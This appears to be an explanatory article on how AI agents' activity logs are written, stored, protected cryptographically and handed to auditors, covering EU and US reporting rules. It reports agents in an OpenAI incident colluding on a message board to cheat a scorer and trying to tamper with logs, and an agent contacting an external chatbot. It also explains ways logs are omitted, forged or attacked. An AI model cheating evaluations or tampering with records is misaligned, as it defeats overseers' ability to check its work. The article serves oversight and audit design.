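# External monitoring and logging for audits of AI systems: who keeps the record and how it reaches auditors

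## What a monitoring and logging arrangement consists of

External monitoring and logging of AI systems is how people outside an organisation find out what its AI systems received, produced and did. The subject has grown with the spread of AI agents, which take actions such as running code or sending email with little human direction. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system, and it may also have developed it. An *auditor* is a party outside the operator that checks a claim about the system against evidence. Auditors are rarely present when an agent acts, so their main evidence is a *log*, a time-ordered record of the system's inputs, outputs and actions. Someone other than the auditor writes the log, keeps it and hands it over.

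### One email and five roles

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a dispute an auditor might face. A firm runs an agent that summarises folders of documents and emails them out, and the firm says "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window. Suppose an auditor has to check the firm's statement months later. The agent's own log contains the confirmation, and the mail gateway, a server that every outgoing email must pass through, has an entry for the delivery. But the authorization server, which issues the agent's permissions, has no permission on file for this email.

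What the auditor can conclude from these three records depends a good deal on where each came from. The *writer* of a record is the party or program that creates its entries. Here the writers are the agent's software, the gateway and the authorization server. Having three is unusual, because the software that runs an agent and calls tools on its behalf, known as the *harness*, normally writes the log as well. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in every one. To rely on the confirmation in the chat window, the auditor therefore has to trust the same software that sent the email, which isn't necessary for the delivery entry. Zhao asks operators to name the writer of each record before anyone checks a claim, and notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging,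 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

The people who store a record can be different from those who write it. NIST's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), a draft from the US standards institute, treats generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of log data as separate steps, and a different team can be in charge of each. Ojewale (2026) builds the same separation into software in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Small programs emit the entries, an append-only store holds them, and auditors read them through a dedicated interface. In the email dispute, the firm's identity team exports the authorization log and its IT department exports the gateway log. Either team could alter its file during export, even if the server that wrote it worked correctly.

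Someone then has to read the record. Financial auditing has settled rules for choosing what to examine. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets audit standards for companies listed in the United States, and its *AS 1105* lets auditors examine every item, specific items such as suspicious or unusually large ones, or a sample. A month of external emails might be few enough to read in full, but an agent that makes a million tool calls leaves a log that only a program can read from end to end. Under the standard, an auditor who examines only the suspicious entries cannot project the result to the rest.

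The last role is the trigger for reading the log, such as a complaint from the person who received the email or the date of an annual audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a mixture for the companies that build the most capable models: periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks on things that change from day to day. The trigger also affects how long the log needs to be kept. If the firm deletes the log after 90 days, nobody can use it to investigate a complaint that comes a year after the email.

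### How the log reaches the auditor

The simplest way for an auditor to get logs is to ask the operator to export them to a file. The operator controls both the file and when it is exported, which is why the PCAOB standard ranks evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through others. The standard also covers electronic information that the company received from an outside source and passes on to the auditor, such as a gateway log from an external mail provider. In that case, the auditor should find out how the company received and kept the information, and either test whether the company modified it or test the controls that would have prevented modification.

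Alternatively, the harness or the gateway can send each entry to an outside body as the event happens. The operator cannot secretly revise a copy once it has been sent, but may still decide what to send.

An operator can also deposit the log with a third party, and the auditor then collects it there. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal infrastructure of AI agents, predicts that when records are stored on a third party's platform, the operator's auditor will require a controls report on that platform, which means the storage provider must be audited as well.

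Some logs are too sensitive to leave the company that holds them, so auditors read them on site. In the summer of 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated an incident involving agents at OpenAI by reading *transcripts*, the full text of individual agent runs, on the company's premises. According to METR (2026), the plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August. The first return visit was to clarify how OpenAI had put the datasets together and to let the investigators run more experiments. The second was to give them a broader set of transcripts, because their second report had noted limits to the completeness of what they had seen. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a stricter form of on-site reading, in which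 technical evaluators read logs of adversarial tests in a clean room with no outside network connection and no way to export data.

Finally, the log can stay where it is while the auditor queries it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes this kind of access by granularity and quantity. Granularity is the level of detail the auditor receives, which may be summary statistics, records without names, or records that identify people. Quantity ranges from every record, through approved search queries, down to particular records that the auditor must give a compelling reason to see. In the email dispute, a query might ask how many external emails in March had no matching permission. The auditor would receive only a number, and nobody outside the firm would read the emails. But the auditor could not check the number against the emails, so the arrangement would have to provide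 some other reason to trust the program that counted them.

### Monitoring and logging

Monitoring means watching an action as it happens and possibly stopping it, while logging means keeping evidence for later. The two often run on the same equipment, but either can exist without the other. Chan and colleagues compare monitoring to a messaging service that filters out harmful messages as they are sent, and logging to one that stores everyone's chats for later analysis. They report that some cloud providers already offered business customers language models with abuse monitoring but no logging, although Google's "no-logging" provision still kept logs for 72 hours.

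A monitor at the firm's mail gateway could have held the March email until it found a valid permission, which a log cannot do. But a monitor has to decide immediately, so it suits violations that can be recognised immediately, such as using a forbidden tool, leaking sensitive data or exceeding a usage cap. A hiring agent with a slight bias would probably pass every such check, because the bias appears only across many decisions, and finding it takes stored records. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) treats agents as a case of an old problem in economics, that of delegating work to someone who knows more about it than you do. He argues that conventional monitoring may fail for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

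Many designs combine the two. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tests a system that checks each tool call against the operator's policy, decides whether to allow it, and logs the decision before returning it. If the system cannot write the log entry, it gives no decision. The agent's software then either refuses the call or lets it go ahead and marks the gap, depending on what the operator chose in advance. Even this log records only decisions, so an auditor who finds "allowed" in it still does not know whether the call ran. In tests with 155,946 requests and a range of deliberate faults, 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting, and another 287 requests got a log entry but no answer.

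Monitoring and logging are also two of the three measures that Chan and colleagues proposed for making agents visible to outsiders, and they based both on existing schemes. The first measure is the *agent identifier*, a label showing that an agent, or a particular agent, produced an output. It could be a watermark on an image or a header on a request to a booking site, and it may carry further information, such as who the user is, which tools the agent can access and how the underlying model performed in tests. Identifiers would help in the email dispute if the agent shared its mail account with a member of staff, because the gateway's entry would not otherwise show which of them had sent the message. The other two measures are *real-time monitoring* and *activity logs*. Both the company that serves the agent to users and the providers of the tools it calls can operate them, but the company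 has access to all the agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider such as a booking site sees only the requests that reach it.

The paper lists options but does not test them. It is mainly about what information to collect and who should have access to it. Most of the work from 2026 is about a further question, whether the auditor can believe that information.

### Integrity, completeness and truthfulness

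A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed its entries since they were written. The usual protection is a *hash*, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so an edit to an old entry breaks every later link. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades integrity on four levels: no protection, a store that accepts only additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures that a third party can verify.

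A log is *complete* if it includes every relevant event, and *truthful* if each entry correctly describes something that happened. Financial auditors have long tested for similar properties. The PCAOB standard separates "occurrence" (the recorded transactions took place) from "completeness" (the accounts include all the transactions they should). It also directs auditors to test either the accuracy and completeness of any information the company produced, or the controls over that accuracy and completeness.

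A log can pass hash-chain verification and still be incomplete or false. Dai and colleagues tested this on a coding harness called aider. They added a hash chain over its log, then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because a hash fixes whatever text the harness supplies, and the harness had supplied a false account from the start. The logs therefore had integrity, but half lacked completeness and the other half lacked truthfulness. Zhao proves a general version of the point about completeness.

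A complete log must also include enough detail about each action. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned, so the auditor cannot reconstruct the event. They therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of required fields recorded for each action. If the firm's log had an entry for the March email but no recipient, the auditor could not match the email to a permission.

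### Who might falsify or lose the record

Records can go wrong through omission, rewriting or fabrication, to use the categories of Dai and colleagues. This can happen without anyone intending it, so faulty harnesses are a concern as well as dishonest people. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model's reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and instructs the model to send just one, but its log records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the software as released, 19 logs had gaps from this or one similar kind of rejection. Only 33 of all 365 unaltered logs in the study would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, but nothing in a log showed whether it was one of the 33.

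The agent also has a motive to tamper with the record. In the OpenAI incident, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a scored exercise. Greenblatt (2026) reports that their efforts to trick the scorer included attempts to tamper with logs. The operator has the most obvious motive, because the audit tests its own claim. Without forging anything, it can export a narrow selection of the record or keep too little to begin with.

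The party that stores the log can alter it or lose it. In Shaw's example, an agent issues a $450 refund moments before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The remaining chain of entries is shorter but still passes verification. When he set a database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, and every chain still passed verification.

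The last part of the arrangement is the auditor. An auditor who takes a copy of the record can leak it, and if the auditor's income depends on the operator, the auditor has a reason not to examine gaps in the record closely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between audit work and the industry.

### The assumption summary

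No arrangement guards against all five parties at once, so it is useful to compare arrangements by what each requires people to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues rate whole audits in a similar way, using four assurance levels that rise as the auditor relies less on the company's word. The auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the upper two levels were not yet feasible.

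Three questions cover most of what matters about a logging arrangement: who must be honest, whose collusion would defeat it, and which failure would leave no trace. The answers form an *assumption summary*, which ends the description of each of the five arrangements below: self-reporting, cryptographic logs, records kept by a second party, live reporting to an outside body, and evaluators inside the company.

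For example, the firm's authorization log, taken alone, is reliable only if the team that runs the authorization server and whoever exports the file are honest. If the server team colludes with the people who run the agent, they can add a backdated permission after the email is sent. The log also doesn't show whether an employee read an email before approving it.

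## The operator keeps the logs and reports on itself

In most deployments, the operator's own software writes the log and the operator stores it. Outsiders learn what the operator chooses or is legally required to tell them.

### The case for leaving it to the operator

The operator is in the best position to know what happened, because it can record things that leave no trace anywhere else. The report on agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities recommends logging an agent's actions and its reasoning, including how it broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). In the email dispute, the gateway's entry shows only that a message left the firm, while the agent's reasoning might show why it went to a press address.

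To read an agent's log, outsiders would also have to learn what the internal tools do, which permissions are normal and which alerts are usually false alarms. Learning what the staff know could take years at a large AI company, and the systems would keep changing in the meantime. METR's investigators ran into a small version of this problem with OpenAI's datasets.

Secrecy is also a concern, because logs can contain customers' documents, passwords and details of unreleased models. Google's guidance on agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, warns that logs are a target for attackers and need their own protection. Each copy sent to an outside body gives attackers another place to steal the data from.

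Finally, self-reporting is cheap. The operator needs logs anyway to fix bugs, so the extra cost is mostly the staff time to write a report. Nobody has to set up an inspectorate or pay an audit firm.

These are good reasons to rely on an honest and careful operator, but an outsider can't tell whether a given operator is one. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". The article gives examples of voluntary reporting that fell short in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, the document that normally describes a model's safety testing. Even an honest operator's logs can be incomplete, because harnesses can leave events out by accident.

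### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in border control or law enforcement. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give an estimate, made when the Commission was preparing its proposal, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. An agent that summarises folders and emails them out would probably be among those systems.

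Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* text, the log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. (The *provider* develops the system or puts its name on it, and the *deployer* uses it. An operator can be either or both.) The article specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For a hiring agent, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

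Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls.

Six months is short compared with the time enforcement can take. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, five years from an infringement to fine the operators it supervises directly. If six months is an appropriate period for a given system, its operator can lawfully delete the log four and a half years before that deadline. The AI Office can order these operators to retain any data it considers necessary, but an order can't recover a log that has already been deleted.

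ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* requires a provider to give an authority access to the logs "upon a reasoned request". The authority therefore needs a reason to ask, and it may not have one if it hasn't heard about an incident.

Incident reports are meant to supply that reason. The European Commission's *Article 73* text requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, or to the AI Office for systems under its supervision. The report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A first report can be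 incomplete. A deployer that discovers an incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities.

Article 73's reporting deadlines start when the operator becomes aware of an incident, so an operator that rarely reads its own logs has fewer deadlines to meet. The provider also investigates its own incidents. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 has no similar rule against deleting logs and does not require the provider to attach them to its report.

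Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. The logging, retention and access duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

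Holistic AI's *Article 113* text shows that the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73, on incident reporting, is in Chapter IX, so the duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it's hard to see whom Article 73 binds before December 2027. The guidance is also behind schedule. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission published a draft, with a reporting template, that September.

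Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has separately required the largest AI companies, those providing general-purpose models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Here too, they don't have to transfer logs routinely.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, but only outside tests designed to elicit this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher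 risk of catastrophe. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general can seek in court.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

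Both are laws about reports. Neither prescribes what an agent's log must contain or makes the developer submit one with its report. (Illinois has gone further and requires annual third-party audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.)

| Rule | Applies from | What the operator must do | What an outsider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
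| EU Article 12 | 2 Dec 2027 or 2 Aug 2028 | Build in automatic logging | Nothing |
| EU Articles 19 and 26 | 2 Dec 2027 or 2 Aug 2028 | Keep logs for at least six months | Nothing |
| EU Article 21 | 2 Dec 2027 or 2 Aug 2028 | Open logs to an authority that gives reasons | Logs, on request |
| EU Article 73 | 2 Aug 2026, on paper | Report serious incidents within 15, 10 or 2 days | A report |
| EU Article 55 | 2 Aug 2025 | Report serious incidents involving the largest models | A report |
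| California SB 53 | 1 Jan 2026 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | A report |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 Jan 2027 | Report within 72 hours | A report |

Articles 19 and 26 only require an operator to keep its logs, and Article 21 requires it to hand them over if an authority asks. Under the other reporting rules, the operator writes the account itself. None of these rules requires it to send its logs to anyone routinely.

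### What a log should contain, and whose job it is

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The two most relevant are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft (hence the "pr") that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. According to Zhao, standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging as of September 2026. Until a finished standard is officially recognized under the Act, there is no agreed list of fields for operators to comply with and authorities to enforce.

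A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is more specific. It covers how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. By Zhao's account, it requires audit records to have at least seven fields and to be tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. One field is the action the agent requested, but none is for the action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met this minimum could show that the firm's agent had asked to send an email on 6 March without showing that it was going to the press. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends logging such arguments. The IETF draft also leaves the agent's policy and the definition of compliance to each deployment. It is a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

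Bengio and colleagues divide responsibility for logging by position in the supply chain. The agent's developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. The developer should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer should configure the logging for its own setting, protect the logs against tampering, and set up alerts for problems. When agents from different organisations work together, whoever runs the *orchestration layer*, the software that assigns tasks to them, has to keep their logs coherent.

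This division of labour is sensible because a deployer can't add reasoning traces to a product that doesn't expose them, and a developer can't know which actions are sensitive in a particular law firm or hospital. It also gives an auditor two organisations to ask, which helps if their interests differ. But when an AI company runs its own agents internally, it is the developer, the deployer and probably the orchestrator as well, so all the duties fall on it.

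Bengio and colleagues also report that regulators are converging on a baseline of logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent decided. That seems to overstate what the current rules require. Article 12 requires automatic logging, but it doesn't mention tamper-evidence, and it calls only for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

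### One voluntary report

Companies sometimes publish more than the law requires. OpenAI has published reports of misaligned behaviour by its own systems, including one about an agent that reached an external chatbot. OpenAI says the activity triggered a flag within 15 minutes and the agent was stopped 2.5 hours later. The episode probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the laws above, unless it caused serious harm or showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

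The two times in this account imply that the agent carried on for more than two hours after the flag, which is long for a system that works at machine speed. They are also specific enough that a former employee, for instance, could disprove them if they were false. The company behind the chatbot presumably has its own record of the requests it received, which could confirm the contact and roughly when it took place, but members of the public can't see that record.

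Outsiders have to take much else on trust. Only OpenAI's logs could show whether the 15 minutes began at the agent's first contact with the chatbot or later, what the agent sent, and why stopping it took so long. Perhaps nobody read the alert, or someone read it at once and spent two hours deciding what to do, and these problems would need different fixes.

Readers would find it harder to check how many similar episodes the monitoring missed. OpenAI's report on one quickly flagged case would read the same whether its monitor caught every such agent or only one in ten. To judge the monitor, a reader would need to know how many runs it covered and how it performed in tests with known violations, and would also need some reason to believe those figures.

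One good reason to believe what OpenAI chose to publish is that it includes an embarrassing delay, which a company inventing a story would be unlikely to make up. But a company could also be candid about a minor episode and silent about a worse one.

### When does it pay to report?

Suppose an operator has had an incident, and the law requires a report. Suppose also that it cares only about money. If it reports, it pays a cost *C*, which includes staff time, legal advice and whatever the regulator makes it do next. If it conceals the incident, there is some probability *p* that outsiders find out, in which case it pays a penalty *F*. It will report only if

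*p* × *F* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*F*.

If reporting costs an operator $200,000 and the penalty is California's maximum of $1 million, the operator will report only when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so it could be lower. With a penalty of $250,000, the chance of discovery would have to be above 80%.

The state penalties are weakest for the incidents that are most expensive to report. Suppose reporting would cost the operator $2 million, because it expects to have to take a product offline for a few days. Then *C*/*F* is 2, and a probability can't be higher than 1, so even an operator that was certain to be caught would save money by keeping quiet and paying the fine. New York's $3 million penalty for repeat violations lowers the threshold to 67%, which is still high.

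European fines can be much larger because they can rise with turnover. For operators that the AI Office supervises directly, the European Union's amending regulation makes any infringement of the Act, which would include a failure to report, subject to the fines in Article 99(4) of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million, so spending €2 million on reporting would be worthwhile if the chance of discovery was above 0.7%. The AI Office can also charge a company that obstructs an investigation up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day in this example. This daily charge applies only once an investigation has begun, so it does little to encourage a company to report an incident that nobody outside has heard of.

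A company caught covering up an incident may also lose money because customers and investors trust it less. If that loss is *R*, the condition becomes *p* × (*F* + *R*) > *C*. If *R* is $50 million and *F* is California's $1 million fine, the $2 million report is worth making when the chance of discovery is above about 4%. For a large company, *R* is probably bigger than any state fine. But concern for reputation can also discourage reporting, because a company that reports its incidents may look less safe than a rival that has just as many but doesn't report them.

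Transformer argues for protecting whistleblowers because they raise *p*, the chance that deceptive practices come out. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against the employees who work on these risks, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. Suppose that 20 employees know about an incident and that each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. At California's maximum penalty, that is enough to make the $200,000 report cheaper than the expected penalty for concealment. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 10%, and concealment is cheaper again. An operator can therefore lower its risk of exposure by restricting who sees the logs, and it can give security as the reason.

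The chance of discovery also depends on the incident. In the email dispute, the person at the press address knows the email arrived. But an agent that misbehaves entirely inside the company's network may leave no evidence that an outsider could find. If operators respond to these incentives, their published reports will overrepresent incidents that outsiders could have discovered anyway.

Real companies don't rely only on this calculation. OpenAI published its account of the external chatbot with no obvious legal duty, perhaps because its staff thought it was right or because a reputation for candour is valuable. The calculation shows the effect of the penalties alone, which matters most for an operator with little reputation to lose.

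### Assumption summary

This arrangement relies on the operator being honest at every step. That includes the people who build the harness, those who store and export the log, and those who decide what counts as an incident.

The operator can defeat this arrangement without colluding with anyone. If the developer and the deployer are different companies, they would both have to hide an incident that both know about.

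A failure leaves no trace if nobody outside the operator noticed its effects and either the harness never logged it or the operator logged it, did not report it and later deleted the record.

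## Cryptography makes later changes to the log detectable

An operator that keeps its own log can edit it at any time before an auditor sees it. Cryptography can make most of these edits detectable while the operator still keeps the log. As the log grows, the operator regularly gives outsiders a short fingerprint of it, and an auditor who receives the log months later checks it against those fingerprints.

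### The case for cryptographic logs

An auditor can check a log for later changes without trusting the party that stores it. The check relies on hash functions and a *checkpoint*, a signed hash that fixes the state of the whole log at one moment. If someone other than the operator has held the checkpoint since that moment, the operator can't edit an earlier entry and still produce a log that matches.

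An operator can also give a checkpoint to a regulator, or even to a competitor, without exposing its customers' documents. The checkpoint is a hash, and with SHA-256, a widely used hash function, it is 32 bytes long whether the log has ten entries or ten million, and nobody can work back from it to the entries. The logging software does only a few extra calculations per entry.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the log's operator is completely untrusted. They accept that nobody can stop the operator from altering or destroying records it holds, so they aim only to detect tampering. Detection requires somebody to check, because if the operator knows that nobody will ever look at a particular checkpoint, it can tamper undetected with the entries that checkpoint covers.

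Auditors can check a random sample of checkpoints. If they check 1% of them and each act of tampering affects only one checkpoint, an operator that tampers once has a 99% chance of escaping detection, while one that tampers 500 times has less than a 1% chance. Random checks are therefore good at catching repeated tampering, but to catch a single cover-up, an auditor would have to examine the checkpoints around the incident.

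### Hash chains

The simplest way to fingerprint a growing log is a hash chain, in which the hash for each entry depends on the hash before it:

*C*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is entry *i*, *C*ᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the designer picks a fixed starting value.

Suppose the firm in the email dispute has a log of 10,000 entries, and the March email is number 6,000. If someone at the firm changes the recipient in that entry, the entry no longer matches *C*₆₀₀₀. Correcting *C*₆₀₀₀ makes *C*₆₀₀₁ wrong, and so on to the end of the log, so a careless edit is easy to spot.

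Hash functions are public and use no secret, so the firm can hide an edit by recomputing all 4,001 hashes from the edited entry onwards. This takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. The new chain is as valid as the old one, and an auditor who receives only the new chain has nothing to compare it with.

The firm couldn't do this undetected if it had given *C*₁₀₀₀₀ to a regulator on 31 March. It would then have to find a different log that ends in the same 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256. An outside party that stores or countersigns checkpoints, as the regulator does here, is called a *witness*. An insurer, a university or another AI company could also be one. Without a witness, a hash chain protects mainly against accidents and clumsy edits.

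### Keys that the machine deletes after use

Sometimes an intruder gets to the logging machine before the machine can get a checkpoint to a witness. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked on this problem in the late 1990s. One of their examples is an electronic wallet that connects to its bank only occasionally. The machine starts with a secret key, *A*₀, which a trusted computer elsewhere also has. It uses key *A*ᵢ to compute a tag for entry *i*, and then hashes the key to get the next one:

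*T*ᵢ = MAC(*A*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ)

*A*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*A*ᵢ)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only someone with the key can compute. Because *C*ᵢ is the hash-chain value, each tag covers the whole log up to that entry. The machine then permanently deletes *A*ᵢ.

An intruder who takes over after entry 7,000 finds the key *A*₇₀₀₁. Hash functions can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover *A*₆₀₀₀, the key needed to compute a valid tag for an altered entry 6,000. The trusted computer can still check every tag because it has *A*₀ and can compute all the later keys by repeated hashing.

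*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) gives formal definitions and security proofs for this kind of scheme and applies it to access logs that must survive break-ins. *Forward security* means that an attacker who steals the current key can't use it to forge earlier entries.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that nothing can protect entries written after a takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Cryptography also cannot prevent an intruder from deleting entries. It can only ensure that the trusted computer detects the loss once the two machines are back in contact.

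Real systems are also vulnerable during the short delay between an event and the moment the software seals its entry. Linux first puts log messages in a queue, and the delay grows when the system is busy. An attacker can flood the machine with events, gain full control, and edit the evidence while it is still in the queue. Hoang, Wu and Yuan report in *Faster Yet Safer* that this attack, published in 2020, broke every secure logging system then available for Linux. The researchers who found it built a replacement that seals each message before it enters the queue, which adds 8–11% overhead to programs that log heavily. A faster design by Hoang and colleagues seals a 256-byte message in 205 nanoseconds. At that speed, sealing the log of an agent that makes a million tool calls would take about a fifth of a second.

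All these schemes assume that the machine follows the protocol until someone breaks into it. An operator that plans to cheat can save a copy of *A*₀ on the first day and forge any entry later. Evolving keys therefore help detect tampering by third parties, but an auditor who doubts the operator still needs a witness.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is also slow to check. To show that one entry belongs to a log, the operator has to send a hash for every entry between it and the checkpoint. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach calculate that the operator would send 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB, compared with about 3 KB in their own design.

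The saving comes from a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs. In a log of eight entries with hashes *a* to *h*, the operator hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, *c* and *d* to get *cd*, and so on. It then hashes those four results in pairs to get *abcd* and *efgh*, and hashes these two together to get the *root*. The signed root is the checkpoint.

Now let the March email be the sixth entry, and let the auditor already hold the root. The firm sends the auditor the entry and three hashes: *e*, *gh* and *abcd*. The auditor then does four calculations:

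1. Hash the entry to get *f*.
2. Hash *e* with *f* to get *ef*.
3. Hash *ef* with *gh* to get *efgh*.
4. Hash *abcd* with *efgh*, and compare the result with the root.

A match shows that the entry was in the log, in its current form, when the operator made the checkpoint. If the firm had changed the recipient, *f* and everything calculated from it would be different. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

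The three hashes form an *inclusion proof*. Doubling the size of the log adds only one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that comes to 640 bytes. For a billion entries, the proof would be 960 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that the firm has only added to the log since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the auditor has checkpoints from when the log had six entries and when it had eight. The old root was the hash of *abcd* and *ef*. The new root is the hash of *abcd* and *efgh*, and *efgh* is the hash of *ef* and *gh*. If the firm sends *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*, the auditor can recompute both roots. If the firm had altered the second entry between the two checkpoints, no single value of *abcd* would produce both roots. For a log of a million entries, the proof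 contains at most 21 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach also attach labels to the tree. If the software flags each external email as it writes the entry, every hash above that entry carries the flag too. An auditor can then ask for all the external emails, and the operator can prove that it omitted no flagged ones, because every branch it skips has no flag. The same technique lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed retention rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. That would suit a law like the EU AI Act, which lets operators discard logs after a minimum period. The technique depends on the software setting the flags correctly.

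The prototype was fast enough for most purposes even on 2009 hardware. It handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

### Certificate Transparency

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes a system that uses Merkle trees to monitor the web's certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. A careless authority might issue a certificate for a bank's site to a fraudster. Authorities submit their certificates to a public log, whose operator returns a signed timestamp for each one and promises to add it to the log's tree within a fixed time. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request, and anyone who holds a signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof.

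Browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that doesn't appear in a log. An authority would then have to log every certificate it wants browsers to accept, so the scheme deals with omissions as well as edits. An agent's log lacks this protection, because an email arrives whether or not the harness records it. The firm in the email dispute could add it by having its mail gateway reject any message from the agent that lacks a signed receipt from the log.

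The other difference is that certificates are public. Millions of site owners have a reason to look for mistakes in the certificate logs, whereas an operator's logs are confidential, and an auditor may be the first person to read them.

### Two designs for AI systems

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these techniques in a log for AI agents. Each entry has eight fields, which cover the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, what ran, what changed as a result, which documents and code versions were involved, and which other agent (if any) delegated the task. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it. Bengio and colleagues recommend logging the reasoning, and without it an auditor who wants to know why an agent acted would need another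 record.

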